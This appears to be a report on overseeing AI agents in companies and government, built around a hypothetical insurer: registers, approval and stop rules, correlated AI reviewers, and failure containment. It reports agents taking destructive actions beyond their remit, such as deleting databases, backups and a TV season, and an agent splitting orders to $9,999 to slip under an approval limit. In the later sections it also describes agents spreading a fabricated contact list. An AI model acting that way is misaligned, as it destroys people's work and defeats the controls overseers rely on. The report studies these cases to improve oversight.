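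Local operation may also leave oversight with technical teams rather than business units. PwC surveyed 310 US business leaders in September and October 2025, and 56% said that IT, engineering, data or AI teams led their work on responsible AI. PwC describes this as moving responsibility closer to the people who build the systems. But at an insurer, those people usually work in a technical department, while the people who know the claims work elsewhere. In PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI*, no respondent named business units as the main owner.

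Research on the performance of these arrangements mostly measures profit or procedure. An IBM report found a 36% higher return on AI projects under a centralized hub-and-spoke model than under a decentralized one, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored the maturity of their safeguards on a four-level scale. Organizations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8. This difference may arise because well-run companies are more likely both to name an owner and to have mature safeguards. Neither study shows that one arrangement causes less harm.

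### How many companies know what agents they run

A federation depends on its register of agents, and many companies do not have a reliable one. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they had not known about, yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of the respondents were therefore highly confident even though they had found unknown agents. Some of the discoveries may reflect good monitoring, since a company finds unknown agents only if it looks for them. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

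Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a separate survey commissioned by Strata, which sells identity software. Only 21% of organizations kept a register that updated in real time, and another 32% kept one that did not. Many kept their records in more than one place, such as a custom database and the system that manages employee logins. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere their agents ran. Without that link, the insurer could discover that an agent had made a wrong payment but not know who was responsible for the agent.

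Other surveys had similar findings. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026*, which the software company AvePoint commissioned, surveyed 750 business leaders and found that 21.1% of their organizations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that 13% thought their organizations had the right governance for agents. That figure is old for a technology that companies are adopting so quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of large companies expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in the year to mid-2026.

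Survey results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 technology leaders at organizations with revenues of at least a billion dollars, and 81% said they could deploy and govern AI at scale. In another Deloitte survey, of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents. Governing agents is harder than governing AI in general, and most people in the smaller survey were senior executives judging work they were responsible for. Results on incidents differ just as widely. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in a year, while in McKinsey's about 8% of organizations reported an AI-related incident. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, although surveys with different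 sponsors show that incomplete registers are common.

### Chief AI officers in the US government

The US government has a federated arrangement with public rules. According to Brookings, at least 57 federal agencies had appointed a chief AI officer under President Biden's rules by July 2024, and the Trump administration kept the role. Companies have since adopted the role too. In IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*, 76% of surveyed organizations had one in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, although a jump that large may partly reflect a different sample or a looser use of the title.

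Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set the current federal rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). His office sets minimum practices, chairs a council that coordinates the agencies, and collects a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Each agency chooses its own uses, and its head may let officials throughout the agency accept risk. The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other material effects. An agency that cannot properly reduce the risks of such a system must itself stop using it.

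The chief AI officer promotes AI within the agency but can also waive the minimum practices for a high-impact use, as *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains. These two jobs can conflict. A government fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". NASA's safety staff had a similar conflict before the Columbia accident, when they depended on the programmes they were supposed to check. Agencies must publish their waivers, which gives outsiders a chance to object, but an officer whose success depends on adoption still has a reason to grant them.

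The inventory shows that an agency can fail to follow a central rule for years. Agencies have had to publish their AI uses since 2020, but the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). The agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024. Its officials told auditors that, as of March 2025, each of these had been ended, paused or never deployed, FedScoop reported. The rules also require agencies to report uses they retired within the past year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the gap from outside. A company's register is usually private, so an internal auditor may be the only person who can find a similar gap.

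Delegating oversight to local units saves work at the centre, but those units need staff to carry out the rules. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

### Can software supply visibility and enforcement?

Critics argue that the federated model often exists only on paper. In Public Spectrum's *Your operating model is producing a false sense of AI governance*, Nick Koleits of the consultancy Mantel argues that many organizations drift into a hub-and-spoke model without deciding who reviews an agent or who is accountable for it. If the centre cannot see what the units are running, the organization effectively has no common governance. Koleits considers this worse than open decentralization because managers believe they are protected.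 His example is a government team whose automated workflow screens grant applications for six months without review. A missing condition lets ineligible applicants through, and managers find out only when the budget falls short.

Defenders can reply that software can now provide both the visibility and the enforcement. Under BCG's design, the company's systems refuse requests from any agent without a registered identity. A team can still build an agent without registering it, but the agent cannot do anything in those systems, so the centre does not have to rely on units to report honestly.

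This is a good reply for agents that have to pass through a checkpoint, but some agents do not have to. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 40% of respondents said unknown agents commonly appeared in purchased software with built-in automation. An agent that works only on data inside such software may never reach a gateway the company controls. An agent using an employee's login would get through the gateway because it would look like the employee.

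Software of this kind also checks whether an action is allowed, not whether it is right. In Koleits's example, the gateway would have blocked the workflow until somebody registered it, and a review at that point might have caught the missing condition. But once registered, the workflow would have had permission to approve grants, and the gateway would have let every wrong approval through. The same is true of the insurer's agents that record a foreign address and cancel a policy. Someone who knows the grant rules or the insurance still has to check the results.

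Most companies could build this kind of enforcement, but few have it yet. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said their organization automatically blocks actions outside an agent's scope, while 38% said it requires a person's approval and 24% said it requires a log entry. AlgeriaTech reports that in a survey of nearly 1,900 IT leaders by the software supplier OutSystems, only 12% of companies had a central platform for governing the spread of agents.

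The insurer could easily test its enforcement. An employee in one unit could build a harmless agent without registering it and have it try to change the address on a dummy customer record. If the change went through, the central function would know that its register did not control access to customer records, and it could measure how many days passed before anyone noticed.

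## Who may approve an agent and who may stop it

A company that can enforce its rules must still decide how many people have to agree before an agent starts work, and how many have to agree before someone halts it. Approving an unsafe agent usually does more harm than refusing a safe one, which is a reason to require several approvals. There is also a reason to let one person stop an agent, since leaving a faulty one running usually does more harm than pausing a sound one. Both rules have limits, and simple arithmetic shows some of them.

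### One approval or several

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of choosing projects when reviewers sometimes accept bad ones and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, any one reviewer can accept it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

Suppose reviewers at the insurer with 600 agents each catch 80% of unsafe agents and make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve an agent, an unsafe one gets through only when both miss the problem, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If either can approve an agent alone, an unsafe one is blocked only when both catch the problem, so 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of unsafe agents get through.

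| Rule | Unsafe agents approved | Safe agents approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Either of two may approve | 36% | 99% |
| Any of five may approve | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.03% | 59% |
| Two of three must approve | 10% | 97% |

If 10 of every 100 proposed agents are unsafe, requiring both reviewers to approve, instead of either one, keeps out about three more unsafe agents but also rejects about 16 more safe ones. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe agent does more than five times as much harm as a safe one does good. An unsafe agent that pays claims could easily do that much harm, while one that summarizes meetings probably would not. The stricter rule also takes more work, because the second reviewer has to read the 83 proposals that the first approved instead of the 17 that the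 first refused.

Letting any unit approve agents is risky if a team that is refused can try another unit. An unsafe agent submitted to five units in turn has about a 67% chance of being approved. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes a polyarchy in which a reviewer does not know whether someone else has already refused the project. A register of refusals would provide this information. Of the 17 proposals that one reviewer refuses, eight are unsafe, so the next unit would know that the risk of a proposal being unsafe was 47% instead of 10%.

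Requiring everyone's consent can also do harm by blocking safe agents. If security, legal, privacy, risk and IT can each veto an agent, the insurer loses 41% of its safe ones. Sah warns that giving every department a veto may let too few new ideas through, and that people stop developing ideas they expect others to reject. His example is photocopying, for which almost every large office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market.

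A committee can avoid both extremes by requiring two of three reviewers to approve. The insurer then makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than with one reviewer, although it has to consult more people, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes of such intermediate arrangements. Sah's rule is to require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting on average. With three reviewers and 10% of proposals unsafe, the odds that an agent is safe are about 23 to 1 after two approvals and one refusal, and about 820 to 1 after three approvals. The insurer should therefore require two approvals if the loss from an unsafe agent would be less than about 23 times the gain from a safe one, and three if it would be between 23 and 820 times the gain. If the loss would be greater than that, even three approvals are not enough.

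This supports sorting agents by risk. A low-risk agent would need one approval, while an agent that pays claims would need two, one from the unit and one from the central function.

### One person's right to stop

Suppose ten people can see what an agent does, and each has an independent 40% chance of noticing a fault on the day it appears. If only one of them may stop the agent, the chance that someone with that right notices the fault that day is 40%. If any of them may stop it, as any deck hand may suspend flights on an aircraft carrier, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%.

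Each watcher might also raise a false alarm on 1% of days. With ten watchers, the daily chance of a needless halt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which is about one every ten days. Requiring two people to agree would cut this to about one every eight months. But the chance of catching a real fault would fall to 95.4%, and the person who noticed it would lose time looking for someone to confirm it.

If a real fault appears on one day in a hundred, the one-person rule is better as long as a missed fault costs more than about 220 needless halts. If each needless halt wastes 100 dollars of staff time, the threshold is 22,000 dollars. An agent that wrongly paid 250 dollars on each of 90 claims would exceed that threshold, in three hours at 30 claims an hour.

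Some needless halts are deliberate. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of who may halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) reports that people maliciously set off one British train operator's emergency alarms 219 times in 2018, causing over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each time. The insurer can discipline an employee who maliciously halts an agent, but only if it knows who gave the order. Perez also describes a stranger who copied the display name of an agent's owner and got the agent to erase its files, give away its administrator rights and switch itself off.

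People also fail to use the stop controls they have. In February 2026 a man became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Even trained pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. If the insurer's watchers act on only half the faults they notice, the chance that at least one of ten stops the agent falls from 99.4% to 89%.

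Perez found signs of the same problem in 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI, which two language models classified under his supervision. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, though a stop was available in 340 of those. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, so the figure of 340 is rough.

### Blind spots that everyone shares

The calculations so far assume that people miss things independently. Suppose instead that one fault in ten looks normal to every watcher. Ten watchers then catch about 89.5% of faults, and adding more can never raise that above 90%. The insurer's mistaken cancellation of the home cover could be such a fault, since both agents followed their rules and each record looked correct. An eleventh watcher would add only 0.2 percentage points. Someone who looked at different evidence, such as customer complaints,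 and caught half of the hidden faults would add five percentage points.

A company that uses AI models as reviewers faces a similar limit, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve items such as computer programs and solutions to mathematics problems. They estimated how strongly errors in the models' underlying judgements were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The average was about 0.6 among openly available models from different families. It was typically close to 1 for repeated answers from the same model, so asking one model three times barely helped.

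At a correlation of 0.6, two reviewers who each miss 20% of unsafe agents would together approve about 10% of them, instead of 4%. Adding more reviewers does not remove the problem. If each is right with probability p and their correlation is ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the number of reviewers grows:

error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the floor is about 14%, compared with 20% for one reviewer.

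Li and Hai also tested other approval rules. Setting the number of approvals according to how bad each mistake would be, instead of using a simple majority, reduced losses by about 13%. Accounting for the correlations as well brought the reduction to about 16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake was worse, which a company can do without measuring correlations. The tests used benchmark questions with known answers, which are easier to score than real proposals.

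### When a halt does harm

Stopping a system can be more dangerous than aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier. In a chemical plant, for example, cutting the power may release heat and pressure that the running process was containing.

Stopping a system can also cause harm if people leave it in an unsafe state. Perez describes one such accident. In July 2013 the locomotive of a parked oil train caught fire near Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The brakes lost pressure and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

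An agent stopped halfway through paying 1,000 storm claims poses a milder version of this danger. If the bank has sent a payment that the agent has not yet recorded, the agent may pay that customer again when it restarts. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) finds problems with restoring an agent to an earlier saved state, one of which is that doing so does not bring the money back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that the software take a compensating action for each completed step, such as recalling a payment, where one exists.

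Halting an agent that does safety work leaves that work undone. Suppose an agent finds reports of gas leaks in customers' messages and forwards them to an emergency line. If someone halts it at night and nobody takes over, the reports may sit unread until morning.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not specify who may order the halt. Older industries have divided this authority. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. On modern British trains, a passenger who sets off an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform instead of stranding passengers in a tunnel.

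Agents offer more choices than a simple off switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a range of measures, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. It makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary. The insurer could use these measures to give every employee a safe way to intervene:

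| Agent's work | What anyone in the unit may do | What a trained person then decides |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Stop the agent at once | Whether to restart it |
| Paying claims | Block new payments while the current one finishes | Whether to end the run, and how to correct the records |
| Forwarding gas-leak reports | Call the duty manager | When to halt the agent, once a person has taken over |

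Restarting an agent is a form of approval and should need as much agreement as starting it did. Regulators followed this pattern with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded in March 2019 after two crashes. China acted two days before the United States, and neither needed the other's consent. The US order took effect at once, before investigators had established the cause, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The US regulator lifted the order 20 months later, but each aircraft needed specified corrections before it could fly again.

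### When coordination needs a centre

Besides approvals and stops, some decisions about agents set rules that units must coordinate. For example, motor claims and household insurance both use a customer's address, and each needs rules that suit its own work and fit with the other's. Leveson would give such decisions to a central authority. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows with a mathematical model that units can sometimes coordinate better without one.

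The model has two divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in one division, and headquarters knows neither. The first division loses money when its decision d₁ does not fit its local conditions θ₁ or does not match the other division's decision d₂:

profit₁ = −(d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

The second division's profit has the same form, and δ measures the importance of coordination. Each manager puts weight λ, between one half and one, on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. Headquarters weights both equally. The managers report their conditions to headquarters or to each other, but nobody can verify the reports, so they exaggerate.

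Alonso and colleagues find that the centre does better only if coordination is important and the managers strongly favour their own divisions. If λ, the weight managers put on their own division, is below 17/28, or about 61%, the divisions do better by themselves however important coordination is. This is because, as coordination becomes more important (as δ rises), headquarters looks more for a compromise and responds less to each report, so the managers exaggerate more. When they report to each other, they exaggerate less, because each wants the other to know what to expect.

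The difference between local and central decisions can be small. With δ = 1, managers who care only about their own divisions lose 0.50 in the model's units when they decide for themselves, compared with 0.46 when headquarters decides. With λ at 60%, the loss is 0.420 when managers decide and 0.421 when headquarters does. Even a perfectly informed headquarters would lose 0.40. In this example, reducing the managers' bias reduces the loss more than moving the decision to headquarters.

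The result is less favourable to the units when one division decides before the other. The first manager can do what he prefers, knowing that the other will adapt, and the centre then does better at any level of bias if coordination is important enough. The insurer has a similar problem, because household insurance acts on addresses that motor claims has already recorded. This is a reason for the central function to set the rule for shared records, even if the two units can settle other matters between themselves.

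Alonso and colleagues cite BP's exploration business in the 1990s, which had almost 50 semi-autonomous units and encouraged cooperation by rewarding managers who helped other units succeed. Hopkins later used BP as an example of decentralization that endangered safety. Rewards for shared commercial success do not necessarily make anyone more careful about accidents. Alonso and colleagues' model also assumes that headquarters is unbiased and never overloaded, and that everyone has time to report before anyone decides. It is therefore better suited to agreeing on rules in advance than to handling a fault that is spreading through live systems.

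### Effort, speed and working switches

The approval and stopping calculations treat each person's accuracy as fixed but, as Sagan warned, people may become less careful when they know that others are checking. If two reviewers each catch only 55% of unsafe agents because each relies on the other, about 20% of unsafe agents get past both, which is no better than with one careful reviewer. Frequent false alarms could also make watchers less careful, because they may start to assume that the next alarm is false too.

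The calculations also leave out how much damage an agent does before anyone reacts. Ten watchers may be almost certain to notice a fault on the day it appears, but an agent that handles 30 items an hour can make 240 mistakes in an eight-hour day. Limiting how many policies the agent may cancel before a person reviews the results would protect customers even if the watchers were slow.

Finally, the calculations assume that the agent stops when someone tells it to. Perez identified 35 incidents in which an autonomous system caused harm and had no stop, although one would have been possible. In 30 of them, people lacked the technical means to stop the system, not the authority. Most of those systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents, so this is weak evidence about the kind of agent an insurer runs.

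## Whether a failure stays inside one unit

A unit that can stop its own agents within a minute is well protected against mistakes in its own work. It can do much less about a mistake that has already entered another unit's records, or one that agents across the company are making at the same time. How much oversight a company can leave to its units therefore depends on how far failures spread.

### Where agents fall on Perrow's grid

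Perrow placed whole industries on his grid of coupling and complexity. Agents vary too much for that, so each use of an agent needs its own place. An agent that summarizes meetings for one team belongs with the post offices, because its mistakes are easy to see and there is time to correct them. Four common features move agents towards the opposite corner, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled:

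- Shared models. Motor claims and complaints may never exchange data, but a change to the model they both use can alter their agents' behaviour on the same day. A diagram of the company's data flows would not show that link.
- Shared tools and credentials. A credential is a password or key that lets a program into another system. An agent that comes across a powerful one can reach systems its designers never considered.
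- Agents calling agents. According to Reid and colleagues, agents tend to assume that a request from another agent is authorized. An agent with no permission to cancel policies could get one cancelled by asking an agent that has it. If agents can start other agents, those may keep running after someone stops the first.
- Speed. An agent acts within seconds, while a warning can take minutes or hours to pass from a handler to a manager and on to the central function.

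The first three mainly add complexity, and speed tightens the coupling. The insurer with 600 agents could have some in every part of the grid:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Pays fixed-price windscreen claims straight to garages | Writes to customer records that other agents act on at once |
| Loosely coupled | Summarizes meetings for one team | Compares complaints from every unit for a monthly report that a person checks |

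Many agents in use today are probably outside the dangerous corner. Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents across functions on purpose. They also report that customer-facing agents usually hand over a case once, in full, and that often only one agent is active at a time. But the insurer's agent that writes to customer records is in that corner, as the mistaken cancellation of home cover showed.

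### What an agent does during an escalation

Suppose one of the insurer's agents takes an action every ten seconds, such as opening a file or changing a record. A handler notices a fault but needs her manager's permission to stop the agent, and getting it takes 30 minutes. In that time the agent takes 180 more actions and, at the earlier rate of 30 claims an hour, processes 15 more claims. The total is 225 claims if all 15 agents in her unit have the same fault, and 9,000 if all 600 of the insurer's agents have it.

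If she may stop the agent herself and needs one minute to do it, the agent takes only six more actions. This is a strong argument for local stop authority, but that authority does not help when a single action does the damage. For such actions, the insurer has to rely on permissions or delay. If people usually notice a wrong cancellation within four hours and need another half hour to get it reversed, holding every cancellation for five hours would prevent most of the harm. A hold causes few problems for cancellations, but it would spoil a service whose main attraction is a payout within minutes.

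### Faults that look rare from inside a unit

The units can stop a fault quickly, but the central function can see many more faults. Suppose 100 agents running for a week produce one fault on average. A unit of 15 agents would then wait about seven weeks for its first fault, while the central function, with reports from all 600 agents, would see six a week.

This matters most when something changes, for example when a new version of the model doubles the fault rate. The central function would then receive about 12 reports a week. At the old rate, it would receive 12 or more in only about 2% of weeks. In a single unit, the expected number of faults over four weeks would rise from 0.6 to 1.2. A unit head who sees one fault in those four weeks learns very little, because the chance of seeing at least one was 45% at the old rate.

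The central function has this advantage only if units recognize and report their faults and somebody reads the reports. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how a failed use of Anthropic's Claude on coding tasks cost Amazon 1.8 million dollars. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, although spending is much easier to count than wrongly cancelled policies.

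### One model for every agent

The detection figures assume that faults occur independently, but faults in a shared model do not. In the extreme case, every fault comes from the model and affects all 600 agents at once. The average is still six faults a week, but the insurer has 99 weeks with none and then 600 in one week. Counting faults would give neither the units nor the centre any early warning.

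An earlier study for the Australian government, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), warns that standardizing on one model concentrates risk in this way. It gives the hypothetical example of a fraud detection system, like a bank's, with five agents built from the same model. Fraudsters find a way of writing that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Companies usually standardize anyway, since a single model is cheaper and easier to maintain.

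The warning complicates the case for a strong central authority. A central function that requires every unit to use the same model has less to test, but one fault can then affect every unit. Oversight can be centralized without requiring a single model. Suppose the insurer divides its 600 agents equally between two models, each of which has one bad week in a hundred. Bad weeks then come about twice as often, but each usually affects 300 agents instead of all 600. The average number of agents affected per week stays the same, so the division is useful mainly if staff could take over the work of 300 agents for a week but not of 600.

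Real models are less independent than this. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Using a second model therefore reduces the risk of a shared failure but does not remove it.

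A company can also lose a shared model altogether. In June 2026 the US government reportedly ordered Anthropic to shut down two models after Amazon's chief executive told officials that researchers had used one of them to get information about cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*). If all 600 of the insurer's agents ran on a model that was shut down, every unit would have to return to manual work on the same day.

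The insurer could also introduce each new version of a model in one unit first. A fault that affects every agent immediately would then reach 15 agents instead of 600. But the trial would probably miss a rise in the fault rate from one to two per 100 agent-weeks, for the reason given above. The central function has to keep counting faults after the wider release to detect a rise like that.

### Experiments with groups of agents

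Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic experiments, reported in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated 15 kinds of failure in groups of agents, repeated each condition several times, and changed only how the agents interacted. When agents discussed a decision, the majority's view could win even if the moderator opposed it at first. When one agent appeared to have authority, later agents abandoned plans that met the required standards and adopted what that agent preferred. If the same thing happened at the insurer, an agent that relayed messages from head office could lead the units' agents to break their own rules.

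Agents with fixed roles tended to carry on when instructions were ambiguous or conditions changed, instead of stopping to ask. They did worst when the instructions were only partly clear. In simulated markets and queues, agents often settled on strategies that harmed the whole group, even when told to behave fairly. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough. They designed each simulation to make a particular failure possible, so the results show that these failures can arise without anyone asking for them, but not how often a company should expect them.

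Other experiments suggest that agents are poor at catching each other's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticized the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. A unit that receives work from another unit's agent should therefore not rely on its own agents to catch errors in that work.

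An error can also spread without any agent sending a message. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When asked to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, and each lost more than eight hours of working time.

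The case resembles the false note on the insurer's customer record, which also looks like a fact to any agent that reads it. Using models from different companies did not stop the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who created it and on what evidence. At the insurer, the household agent could then refuse to cancel a policy when the only basis for cancelling is a note written by another agent.

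### Scenarios and the three tiers of deployment

Much of the other research on groups of agents consists of reasoning about scenarios. Its main claim, as Reid and colleagues put it in 2025, is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They imagine a manufacturer where one agent misreads the format of a number. The other departments' agents do their jobs correctly, but they act on the result by buying materials, moving workers from other products, and booking trucks and warehouses in three states. The company has committed millions before a manager notices.

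In another example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to save cash. The second requires a senior executive's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first starts placing orders of $9,999. Nobody has measured how likely this is, but the example shows a weakness in limits on single transactions. If the insurer allows payments of up to $200 without confirmation, it also needs to limit the total an agent may pay one customer.

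Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the same method for whole sectors. In their electricity scenario, trading agents move together and destabilize the market. They describe their work as exploratory, and they identify risks to look for without estimating how likely those risks are.

In 2026 Reid and colleagues sorted deployments into three tiers according to the rules that all the agents involved have in common. Their federated tier is the arrangement between organizations described earlier, and the lowest tier has no common authority at all. The insurer could operate in all three:

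| Tier | Example at the insurer | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Motor and household agents use the same customer records | The insurer can stop all of them |
| Federated governance | A claims agent books repairs with a garage chain's agent under a contract | Each company can stop its own |
| Open environment | An unknown customer's personal AI assistant contacts the complaints agent | The insurer can stop its own agent and refuse further contact |

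A company can change tier without deciding to. The insurer may have built its complaints agent for human customers, but it has little control over whether customers send an AI assistant instead. If they do, no single unit can test the whole system, because part of it belongs to someone else.

Reid and colleagues add that a division or even a team can count as an organization in this scheme. The insurer's units would then face some of the problems of separate companies, because the household unit relies on notes from the motor unit's agents but cannot inspect or stop those agents. The central function can still stop the agents in both units.

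### Outages at Amazon

Real incidents show how failures spread, but not how often. Reid and colleagues point out that companies discover many agent failures internally and do not report them, so the public mostly hears about the dramatic ones. Failures that stay inside one unit are especially unlikely to make the news.

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, had a 13-hour interruption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions for a person or program). Both accounts could be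 true, because a misconfigured role can let an agent carry out a drastic step it has chosen.

The interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the problem. A second engineer might have prevented it by checking the permissions beforehand. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for access to live systems. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

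Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Engadget reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The two interruptions were similar in length but very different in reach. Containment depends on how many other systems rely on the one that fails, whether or not an AI agent is involved.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal note written for a meeting listed a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a series of incidents, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that someone deleted the reference to AI before the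 meeting.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting one engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have, so even by its account the failure did not stay inside one unit. The engineer could have checked the advice, but a barrier between that team's work and the rest of the website would have helped whatever the source of the mistake.

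Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. According to documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg describes, a senior vice president also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. In October 2026 it revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results ahead of the choice of tools, as Terkowitz (2026) announced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. Before the March incidents, managers had set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked how many engineers met it. Such a target gives every team the same reason to rely on the same tool.

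### Deleted databases and a lost television season

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup. The blog post *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes what happened. The agent, which came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted both the database and its backups.

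Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds. That is less than the time between two actions of the insurer's agent, so a right to stop the agent would not have helped. The people who decided where to store the key and what it could open were the ones who could have prevented the loss. The backups were supposed to protect the company if the database failed, but the agent could destroy both, which makes this a common-mode failure. Boundaries between units would not have contained the failure either, because the key worked wherever the agent was.

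Reid and colleagues mention a similar case from a user's post on X, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live database a business runs on. An agent that can reach only a test copy may still delete everything in it, but the business can keep running.

A failure that stays within one unit can also be disastrous. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show. The agent had access to the production server, and the deletion came weeks before the release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The reported loss was months of work on a single programme. A central function that considered only failures that cross units would have put this agent in a low tier.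 A rule requiring a backup of every agent's work that the agent cannot reach would have covered both the television season and the startup's database.

### Work that can stay with one unit

Agents that draft, summarize or run searches for people in their own unit are the best candidates for local oversight, because those people can spot a mistake and discard the result before it affects anyone else. Sharing a model with the rest of the company matters less for these agents, although the unit should still report faults so that the central function can count them.

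A unit can also watch and stop its own payment agents if the central function limits the possible loss. If all 15 agents in household claims started paying false claims of 200 dollars, they would pay out 45,000 dollars in 30 minutes and 720,000 in an eight-hour day. A daily limit of 50,000 dollars for the whole unit would cap the loss even if nobody noticed until evening. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agents cannot change it, and apply to the unit's total, because all 15 agents may fail together.

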